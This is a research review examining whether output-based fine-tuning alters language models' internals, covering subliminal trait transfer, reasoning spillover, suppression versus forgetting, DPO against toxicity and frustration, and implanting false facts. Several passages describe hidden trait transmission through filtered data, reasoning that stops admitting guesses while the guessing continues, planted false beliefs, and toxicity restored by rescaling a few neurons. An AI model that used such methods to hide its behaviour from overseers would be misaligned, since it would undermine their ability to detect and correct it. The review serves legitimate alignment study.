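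So equal outputs do not always leave earlier layers free. However, Grillo and Montúfar also found regions where more freedom remains even though no neuron is redundant, and their theorem requires equal outputs on every possible input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) illustrates how much this last condition matters. It describes an attempt to reconstruct a tiny ReLU network, with two hidden layers of four neurons, from its responses to a limited set of inputs. The final outputs alone were not enough, but adding the hidden activations made it possible to recover the network's behaviour almost exactly from far fewer inputs.

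### A shared starting point

Different internals can be compatible with the same outputs, but which ones result from training is not random, because training starts from a particular model. Training on outputs alone can therefore change a model's internals in surprisingly specific ways.

The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to owls, then fine-tune a "student" on the numbers. The student is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. After fine-tuning, it also shows a preference for owls.

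A theorem explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights have moved by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of gradients for the outputs that the student has to copy. Near the starting point, those outputs have changed by JΔ. The student's first step is then proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|².

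A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall, and it moves closer whenever Δ affects the copied outputs. This holds even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait the teacher acquired.

In the two-weight example, suppose both models start at (3, −1) and the teacher moves to (4, −1). The student learns to copy the teacher's sum, which is 3, and ends at (3.5, −0.5). Its first weight has moved halfway to the teacher's, so any trait that depends on that weight also shifts toward the teacher's. Its second weight has moved away from the teacher's, and the difference between its weights is still 4, while the teacher's is 5. Subliminal learning occurs without reaching unseen directions, because the directions that training does affect also influence much else in the model.

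In a deep network the gradients depend on the weights, so a student that starts from different weights may respond to the same data quite differently. The theorem is also local. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers the first step near the shared start, and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change.

Blank and colleagues measured the average change in activations that the instruction causes in the teacher and compared it with the average change that fine-tuning causes in the student. The two directions became steadily more aligned during training, while the alignment in control students stayed around 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers reset the student's activations along its new direction to their original values, more than half of the trait disappeared. When they removed the teacher's direction while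 the teacher was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

This is direct evidence that a loss on outputs can install a particular direction in the activations. Students even acquired random directions that the researchers had added to the teacher's activations and that matched no recognisable trait. The effect was weaker and less consistent when training updated all the weights instead of a small added set.

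A shared start makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted transfer as clear if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
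|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random weights before pretraining, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not random weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The weaker transfers may occur partly because some of the signal is not specific to a model. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Blank and colleagues found that the effect needs an adaptive training method such as Adam, but Tang and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent at a higher learning rate.

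### Shared weights and feedback spillover

A model uses many of the same weights to produce different outputs, so feedback on one output can change others. An experiment with a small classifier of handwritten digits shows this. The classifier has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. A teacher model learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student model with the same starting weights then learns to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, without ever receiving a digit or a label.

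Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The updates that improved copying were only very slightly aligned with those that would have improved digit recognition (average cosine 0.0075), but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps and its effects accumulated.

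They then removed the part of each update that helped with digits. Accuracy fell to 10%, yet the students copied the three trained outputs just as well as before. So a student could do equally well on the training objective whether or not it had learned to recognise digits, and the path that training took determined whether it learned to.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives how training on one set of outputs changes the digit outputs. The two sets have separate final weights and are connected only through the shared layers below. For a single small training step, the change in the digit outputs is proportional to MMᵀ times the direction that would reduce the teacher's own error. The matrix M combines both sets of final weights with a measure of how much learning from a noise image changes the shared features of a digit image. Multiplying by MMᵀ can shrink or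 bend a vector but cannot reverse it, so to a first approximation the student's digit recognition does not get worse. With only three trained outputs, at most three independent directions in the shared features can pass on the signal.

The same reasoning applies to language models. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) gives a formula for how a training step on one text changes the model's probabilities on another. The main factor is the overlap between the gradients for the two texts. In the two-weight example, training with c = (1, 1) also changes an output that depends on the first weight alone, but not one with c = (1, −1).

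Training can change the reasoning a model writes before it answers, even if the grader reads only the final answer. Suppose the grader marks down answers that admit to a guess. The same weights produce the reasoning, so an update that makes such admissions rarer in answers may make them rarer in the reasoning too. Reinforcement learning also affects the reasoning more directly, because its standard update raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring response, including the reasoning, even if the score depends only on the answer.

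Written reasoning is still an intermediate output, not the model's internal state. The model produces it as text and then reads it back as input, and two models can write the same reasoning while their activations differ. In the example, the model might keep guessing but stop writing that it does. Spillover into the reasoning therefore shows that feedback affects more than the scored text, but not that the computation behind the text has changed in the same way.

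### Training that barely moves the features

A model's behaviour can also change a great deal while its internal features hardly change. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 activations, each of size about 1, some positive and some negative. If training raises every activation by 0.0001, the output rises by 1, but the vector of activations moves by only one ten-thousandth of its length. A probe that measures only a few features would not detect the change.

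*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) describes training as "lazy" when a nonlinear model behaves as if it were linear in its weights. The gradient of each output then stays nearly constant, so the two-weight picture becomes accurate, with c set by the starting model. Lazy training can fit new outputs but barely changes the model's internal representations.

How closely fine-tuning resembles lazy training is an empirical question. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning was often lazy when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning need not be lazy, but that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can make it so.

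There are good reasons to doubt that lazy training describes large models in general. In the 2018 experiments, networks performed worse when training was lazy, and the researchers concluded that lazy training could not explain neural networks' success on hard tasks. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) adds that even infinitely wide networks need not train this way, and can perform better when they don't. Lazy training is more plausible in a short, gentle fine-tuning run than in a long run of reinforcement learning.

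### Does output training leave the inside unconstrained?

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) makes the strongest claim against behavioural fine-tuning. Chai argues that RLHF changes a model's outputs without reorganising its internals, and that its internal representations "remain unconstrained". A model that behaves well only because of RLHF is, in Chai's words, "one clever prompt away from misalignment". The paper compares RLHF to a city that keeps order only through police, and proposes building models from modules that compete for resources, so that any module that behaves badly is at a disadvantage. It argues for these claims by analogy with economics and does not test them.

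In theory, a developer cannot tell from a good score on a limited set of outputs which internals the training produced. The digit classifiers are the clearest case. Outputs can still constrain the internals, since exact outputs on all texts would fix a language model's final representation up to a linear map, given enough diversity among its tokens. Training on outputs can also change the internal organisation. Blank and colleagues found that it can install a specific direction in the activations.

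Chai's warning about a clever prompt is more persuasive, and the two-weight example shows when it applies. A model that ends training at (2, −2) is perfect on the trained output, but on a prompt with c = (1, −1) it gives 4 instead of 0. Adding that prompt to the training data would have fixed the problem. A difference that affects no output on any prompt, such as a rescaled ReLU neuron, is harmless unless someone trains the model further. The risk comes from internal differences that change the output on other prompts but not on the training prompts. None of these theorems shows how large those differences are in a real language model.

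## Experiments on small models whose internal structure is known

Measuring such internal differences in a large language model is difficult because nobody has a full list of the variables it needs to compute. If a fine-tuned model stops writing French, someone who sees only its text can't tell whether it has lost the ability to write it or merely stopped using it. Some researchers invent tiny artificial languages and train small models on them. Because they wrote the rules, they know which hidden variables a model has to work out from the text. After fine-tuning, they can check separately whether the model still computes a variable and whether that variable still affects its output.

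### An old ability under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) defined a model's abilities by what it computes, regardless of what it outputs. By their definition, a model can count the letter "a" if a linear probe at some layer can recover the correct count from its activations.

Some of the models were built with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program, such as one that counts a's, directly into the weights of a transformer. The others learned to count by training on strings from an artificial grammar. Each string began with markers for the task and the letter to be counted.

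They then fine-tuned the models to count b's instead. In some runs with the grammar, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining seem to have done this, because they were accurate on strings with the extra b and inaccurate on others.

Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate (the size of each training step), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's but made the models worse at counting b's. They could also still read the number of a's with probes. They called the added part a "wrapper", meaning a small, localised change on top of an otherwise intact ability.

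Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the original task, counting a's. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered this ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, but those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's. The models with the clearest evidence of a wrapper, those that had rarely counted b's, therefore had a modest advantage over the comparison model.

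The same pattern appeared in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists. The most effective procedure cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, the share rose back to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate. A model never trained on twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and needed 3,000 to reach 81%. These percentages are noisy, and under one procedure the share rose to 88%, dropped to 50% and then rose to 75%.

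The wrapper finding did not always hold. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models at a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and at the higher rate fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation. For example, a compiled model stopped attending to the letter "a" when the fine-tuning data offered no shortcut based on that letter. Most of their fine-tuning runs lasted 10,000 steps, which left open what would happen to an unused ability after much longer training.

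### A grammar with half its rules deleted

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran fine-tuning for up to ten million steps using the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as a single root symbol. In each round, every symbol expands into a pair, so after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The language model receives only these tokens, not the 15 symbols above them.

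Each level has 24 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of six pairs, which act as synonyms for one another. No pair belongs to more than one symbol, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole hidden tree from the 16 tokens.

Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token of these sequences. Then they deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol at every level, and continued the same training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. Only one pretraining sequence in 32,768 was of this kind, because each of the 15 hidden symbols in a sequence had an even chance of using a rule that was later deleted.

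Training made the deleted rules less likely only by making the kept ones more likely. The loss did not explicitly penalise using a deleted rule.

To measure behaviour, the researchers had the model generate 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint. They used the original grammar to reconstruct the hidden trees and counted how often a deleted rule appeared at each level.

To measure the internals, they took a sequence x that used only kept rules and made a copy x′, in which one hidden symbol had a deleted expansion instead. The two sequences mean the same thing under the original grammar. The representation overlap compares the activations h that the model computes for them just before it predicts the last token:

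q = average of h(x)·h(x′) / d

Here d is the number of activations, which the researchers first rescaled to a common mean and spread. An overlap q near 1 means that the model still represents the deleted expansion as a synonym of the kept ones. For comparison, they measured the overlap after replacing a hidden symbol with a different one. If q falls to that level, the model no longer represents the deleted expansion as a synonym.

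### Suppression long before loss

Before fine-tuning, the model used deleted rules half the time. This share soon fell to near zero at every level, starting with the lowest, while the representation overlap stayed close to 1. The overlap began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

A linear probe gave the same result. Luo and colleagues fitted it only on sequences with kept rules, yet it could identify a hidden symbol that had a deleted expansion long after the model had stopped writing such expansions.

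To check that the model also used this information, they gave it sequences in which the earlier text used deleted rules but the last token followed from kept ones. To predict that token well, the model had to interpret rules it no longer used. Its predictions stayed close to the best possible until the overlap began to fall, and then got worse.

Including deleted rules in a prompt did not bring them back in the output either. When the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model usually identified the sequence's meaning and continued with rules that had been kept. Much later in fine-tuning, it often wrote a second half that did not fit the first.

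To test whether fine-tuning had removed the ability, Luo and colleagues retrained the model on the full grammar and compared it with an untrained model. After suppression but before the internal change, the model relearned the deleted rules of the upper three levels much faster than the untrained model learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, it relearned only the rules for the root faster, and it relearned the other levels more slowly than the untrained model. On this measure, long training on outputs eventually removed most of the ability, but they ran this test on only one model.

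Relearning time is an imperfect measure of what remains inside the model. It began to rise while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate, because continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less likely and retraining had to undo this. At the lowest level, where an untrained model learns the rules in very few steps, the fine-tuned model was slower than the untrained one from the start.

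### A steady signal and accumulated noise

The two processes depend differently on the learning rate η. Luo and colleagues used Adam, which moves each weight by roughly η per step, however large the gradient is. If successive updates to a weight point the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs vary at random, most of the movement cancels and the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

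about D/η with a steady signal

about (D/η)² with random noise.

Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates (η) spanning a factor of ten. The time to suppression scaled with 1/η and the time to representation loss with 1/η², so with a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and representation loss a hundred times as many.

The steady signal comes from the difference between the old and new next-token probabilities. At the lowest level, about six tokens could originally follow a given token within a pair, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, about three can, each with probability 1/3, so all six probabilities change by 1/6. Higher in the tree, many combinations of rules lead to the same token, and their effects partly cancel, which weakens the signal.

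By this argument, suppression at level ℓ should take time proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three kept rules, each level should take about 1.7 times as long as the one below. The measured curves fit this pattern.

The derivation assumes that the model's features stay fixed, as in lazy training, which is accurate only for the lowest level. When Luo and colleagues trained a linear approximation of the transformer, suppression began on time at the lowest level but too late at the others. Some features must therefore adapt even in the fast phase, although the model keeps its representations of the deleted rules. It is an open problem why the formula works for the higher levels.

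The noise comes from choosing training sequences at random at each step, and it continues after the behaviour has settled. To check that noise causes the slow change, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it excluded any wrong token whose probability had fallen below about 1/3,000 of the most likely token's. Use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall, but the representation overlap declined just as before. Continued pressure against the deleted rules was therefore not what destroyed their representations.

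The researchers could also speed up or stop the internal change without affecting suppression. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, takes effect over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the pull. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. If the noise would take longer than this to erase the representations, weight decay makes them disappear sooner. A pull towards the pretrained weights has the opposite effect. When it was strong enough, the probe stayed almost perfectly accurate for the whole run, but the model still stopped using the deleted rules.

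So a small change to the weights is enough to suppress an ability. A developer who keeps a model close to its pretrained weights to preserve its abilities may also preserve the ones that fine-tuning was meant to remove.

### From the grammar to English and French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a model with about 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone.

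The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. To track its internal representation of French, the researchers compared its activations for ordinary French sentences with those for the same sentences with most words shuffled. The two sets of activations became more alike only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing its ability to represent the meaning of French sentences. Until then, it could also use French text to help predict the English sentence that followed.

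Retraining on both languages gave a similar result. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long as a model that had only seen English. The order of events was the same with fine-tuning on French alone, and in a model trained on English and Turkish, which share much less grammar than English and French do.

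The gap was much shorter than in the artificial grammar. One hundred steps are about 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the pretraining text, so the internal loss began after fairly little fine-tuning. The learning-rate experiments were on the grammar, so accumulated noise is a less certain explanation for the loss of French. It is also hard to say how long either phase would last in a larger model.

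Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned their largest models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-weight versions of the code-writing model Qwen2.5-Coder, on Python files that used only one style of indentation or of text formatting. A similar gap between suppression and internal change appeared only "in limited cases". This only weakly supports extending the result to large models, and even the 1.5-billion-weight model is small by current standards.

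### Drift without a target

The slow phase shows that training on outputs can change a model's internals a great deal without steering them. According to Luo and colleagues, the average update neither preserves nor damages the representations of deleted rules. These representations decay because random changes build up, including along unseen directions. A developer can make them decay faster or slower by changing the learning rate or weight decay, but cannot choose what replaces them. The same noise could also damage useful abilities that the fine-tuning data do not exercise.

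Safety training might not give the same result as this experiment. The deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning did not reward the model for representing them. A model learning to refuse dangerous requests sees those requests in its prompts and has to recognise them. Its training would therefore keep rewarding an internal representation of danger, which might persist.

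Luo and colleagues also studied only supervised fine-tuning on a narrower version of the original data. Reinforcement learning and preference training can directly lower the probability of a response that scores badly, which might change the model's internals differently.

Fine-tuning on new material has a more specific internal effect. In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with randomly drawn ones. The model's predictions first fell back to what it could work out from the levels below, and its activations at the replaced level and above became less sensitive to the hidden symbols. It then relearned the hierarchy level by level. Training on outputs pushed the model's internals towards a particular structure here because the model could not predict the new sequences well without it. When fine-tuning only removes options, as in the main experiment,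 a model can achieve a low loss without reorganising its internal structure.

### The same picture from different networks

Braun and colleagues proved with their elephant example that a network can solve a task perfectly with internals unrelated to it, but they chose those weights by hand. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that output the same image of a skull and whose internals nobody chose.

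Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input. One can also map any neuron's activation across the picture, which makes the internals visible. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues made the second by giving the same architecture new random weights and training it by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture of a skull.

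The evolved and trained networks produce skull pictures that look identical, but their internal structure differs. In the evolved network, the neuron maps are symmetrical from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's maps are irregular and show no symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

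Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation", because separate mechanisms handle the same regularity, here the left and right sides of the face, and changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation", in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

The trained network might contain the same tidy features as the evolved one, but spread across many neurons. This is a reasonable suspicion because earlier theorems show that networks with equal outputs can have final representations that differ only by a linear map. To check, Kumar and colleagues redrew the neuron maps along the main directions in which the activations vary. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one divides up the features. The trained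 network still appeared disorganised, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

The skull example shows that ordinary training can produce internals quite different from those of another network with the same outputs, but not that large language models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper about a toy problem, and do not claim that gradient descent always has this result. Their evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but by their own argument, correct answers cannot show whether the internals improved too.

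Later work has narrowed the claim about gradient descent. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can reach solutions built from reusable parts, but only in networks with a suitable depth and pattern of connections. In other networks, it "silently converges to fractured solutions".

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) obtained more regular internals by adding a second term to the loss. A small helper network compresses and reconstructs the main network's activations, and the main network is penalised when the reconstruction fails. With this penalty, gradient descent produced a picture of a butterfly nearly identical to the one from ordinary training, but with neuron maps that better followed the butterfly's symmetry. Evolutionary search is therefore not the only way to get regular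 internals. However, the penalty acts on activations, so the result does not show that a loss on outputs alone would have been enough.

Sheppard and colleagues mention Cammarata's (2026) suggestion that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought, but reply that being able to describe a representation does not make it a good one.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes representations that are equivalent on all observed outputs but differ under causal intervention. Fine-tuning is such an intervention. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested its effects on networks that began with the same outputs.

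In their simplest experiment, every network computed the absolute value of x, whose graph is a V. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the networks to give the right side of the V a shallower slope and then to restore it, and checked the untouched left side. Networks trained in the ordinary way progressively lost the left side. A hand-built network that used one shared mechanism for both sides mostly kept it, provided the slope changed in small increments. When the new target was a sawtooth, which does not fit the shared mechanism, the hand-built network did worse than the ordinary ones.

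The results for the pictures were similar. After 30 rounds of training on the region around the mouth, the evolved skull was largely intact, while the copy trained by gradient descent had visibly degraded. The more spare neurons Lehman and Stanley added to the evolved networks, without changing their pictures, the more the networks forgot. The evolved network's advantage disappeared when the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull.

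These networks are tiny, but the experiments show that two models with identical outputs can receive the same behavioural fine-tuning and end up behaving differently on inputs outside the training data. The cause is an internal difference that no test of the original outputs could detect.

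## Activations measured before and after fine-tuning

To study a large language model in the same way without an artificial grammar, researchers have to choose a concept, such as anger or truth, and find a way to measure it in the activations. They can then fine-tune the model with a loss that depends only on its outputs and measure the concept again.

Both measurements should use the same text. A model fine-tuned to write calmly also processes its own calm words as it generates, so its activations may look calmer even if training changed only its choice of words. If both versions of the model process one fixed transcript, any difference between their activations must come from the change in weights.

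### Gemma under repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, applied this design to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google that often writes as if in distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. They gave it ordinary questions and unsolvable puzzles in conversations of three to eight turns, in which the user rejected every answer. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, and a response that broke down into capital letters and crying emojis scored 10.

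In the eight-turn conversations, Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the last, and over 70% of the conversations reached 5 or more, the researchers' threshold for high frustration. That share was below 1% for every Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo model they tested. The scores rate only the models' text, and Soligo and colleagues leave open whether the outbursts reflect coherent internal states, role-play or patterns learned from how people express frustration.

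To find out where the tendency came from, the researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo. Base models have had no training in chat, so all six models were given the same partial answers to continue, and the continuations were rated. The partial answers came from 20 of Gemma's frustrated responses, cut off either 20 tokens in or at the first emotional phrase. Claude then paraphrased them so that Gemma's style would not bias the results.

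The three base models behaved similarly. Their average scores were no higher than 1.5 on the puzzles and between 1.5 and 2.3 on ordinary questions, with OLMo the highest. Post-training raised the scores in Gemma and lowered them in Qwen and OLMo. When continuations began at the early cut-off, before any emotion had appeared, post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of them, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's post-training therefore probably amplified the behaviour, but the researchers had no access to its details, so they could not tell which step was responsible. The comparison also covers only text, so it does not show how post-training affected the activations.

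### A fix that worked and one that failed

Soligo and colleagues then used further fine-tuning to try to remove the frustration. They collected calm answers by adding reassurance to the prompts, such as a reminder that proving a puzzle impossible also counts as a win. They deleted the reassurance before training. For DPO, they paired 280 frustrated responses with calm responses to the same kind of puzzle.

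One pass of training on these pairs cut the share of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs were about numbers, but frustration also fell on ordinary questions and in open-ended attempts by an AI auditor to provoke anger, fear or depression. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not drop.

Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm answers did not work, even on the puzzles. Training on a second set of answers, in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, made Gemma slightly more emotional. This may be partly because its responses got longer, which the researchers speculate leaves more room for emotion. On one group of puzzles, the average response grew from 447 words to 836 after training on the first set and 1,074 after the second, but was 433 after DPO.

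Both DPO and supervised fine-tuning score only outputs, but only DPO succeeded in steering them. This might be partly because DPO can directly make frustrated answers less likely, while supervised fine-tuning uses only the calm ones.

### What changed inside Gemma

The researchers used two methods to test whether DPO had reduced frustration inside the model as well as in its text. One restricted which layers training could change. Training only the last 20 layers did not reduce frustration effectively, but training the last 30 worked almost as well as training them all. Training only a few middle layers, either 25–30 or 30–35, was nearly enough and kept average frustration below 1.1 in every test, whereas training layers 40–50 had little effect. If DPO had merely added a filter on wording, training the last layers should have been enough.

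The other method was to measure emotion in the activations. Soligo and colleagues took the matrix that turns the model's last layer into token scores and applied it to earlier layers too, a technique known as the logit lens. They picked out about 1,200 tokens that describe one of six basic emotions, such as anger, sadness or joy, and computed

emotion score = average over that emotion's tokens of (token's score − its usual score) / its usual spread

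An emotion score of 1 means that the activations favour that emotion's words by one standard deviation more than usual, based on 500 samples of ordinary conversation. For scores over a whole conversation, the researchers also subtracted what the scores of random words had in common, because the scores of all words tend to rise and fall together.

Across 12 highly frustrated conversations, average scores for negative emotions in the original Gemma peaked at about 1.5 in the middle layers, and were already high 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional phrase. In the DPO model, they peaked at about 0.5. In a single 12,000-token conversation, measured across layers 30 to 40, anger in the original model averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn. No negative emotion in the DPO model went above 0.2 at any point, even though it was processing the same frustrated responses.

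This is evidence of an activation shift, the weakest of the three kinds of internal change. But the measure depends on which words the activations favour, so it may detect what the model is about to write rather than the cause. A model that had only become less inclined to use angry words would also score lower. The early readings don't rule this out, because a model may already be likely to produce an outburst 40 tokens before it writes one. The layer experiments don't rule it out either, because a model can select its wording in the middle layers.

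Part of the drop might also be a general calmness that has little to do with how the model handles rejection. All 280 training pairs came from one narrow kind of puzzle, and training on such data can leave a constant bias in the activations on any text.

DPO did not remove Gemma's ability to write frustrated responses. The researchers took extremely frustrated responses, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had each model continue. The DPO model's continuations were still highly frustrated 38% of the time, less often than the original model's but about as often as the base model's.

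Soligo and colleagues warn that the same training might work differently in more capable models. Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest that it cannot manage its outputs strategically. A more capable model might learn to stop expressing anger towards a user while an anger-like state continued to influence its actions. Soligo and colleagues are particularly wary of training against emotion in a model's written reasoning, which could remove a warning sign and leave the cause in place. They recommend preventing the instability earlier in training and checking that internal indicators match what the model expresses. Gemma 3 dates from 2025 and is much weaker than today's leading models, so its results offer little reassurance about them.

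### Toxic neurons that DPO left in place

In an earlier experiment on DPO, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured internal parts of a model and then manipulated them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* examines how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text.

They looked at the network's MLP layers, in which each neuron i has two lists of weights. The key kᵢ determines when the neuron becomes active, and the value vᵢ is what it then adds to the activations x that pass from layer to layer:

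layer's output = sum over neurons of mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ depends on kᵢ·x

Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe that distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then searched for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

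DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but left the toxic neurons almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset in the activations x, moving them away from the region where the toxic neurons switch on. Multiplying the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten returned the score to 0.458, about where it had started.

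Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the capability for toxic text rather than removing it. The result with the seven neurons supports this, but it doesn't prove that DPO worked by silencing toxic neurons, because a tenfold increase is a drastic intervention that might make even a mild model produce abusive text.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested in four models whether DPO works by reducing the activation of toxic neurons. They set chosen neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, a technique called activation patching. If the explanation is right, patching the toxic neurons alone should make the original model about as non-toxic as the DPO model.

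| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, with the 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, with every neuron patched that became less toxic | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network, as neurons that promote toxicity became slightly less active and neurons that suppress it became slightly more active. Only about half of all neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity, and the other half partly cancelled out their effect. This is probably why patching only the helpful half made GPT-2 and Mistral even less toxic than DPO did.

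The two studies are compatible. Toxic neurons can bring toxic text back, as Lee and colleagues showed, even though lowering those neurons' activations was only a small part of how DPO suppressed it. Both studies found that activations shifted while the neurons' own directions barely changed, and the return of toxicity in GPT-2 is direct evidence that DPO did not remove the model's ability to produce toxic text.

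### Whether implanted facts register as true

Fine-tuning can make a model avoid something, as DPO did with Gemma and GPT-2. It can also make a model accept a new claim, which the model may represent as true or only repeat.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B through synthetic document fine-tuning. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, so the loss depended only on next-token probabilities.

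After training, truth probes were fitted on 200 true and false statements about unrelated general knowledge, then applied to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. The main exceptions were claims that flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

A persuasive system prompt had much the same effect on the probe readings, but models given only the prompt often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, while the fine-tuned models usually kept to it. A "true" reading on a standard probe is therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model will stick to a claim.

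In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes classified most implanted falsehoods as false, but failed on all the false facts about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about plausible earlier events.

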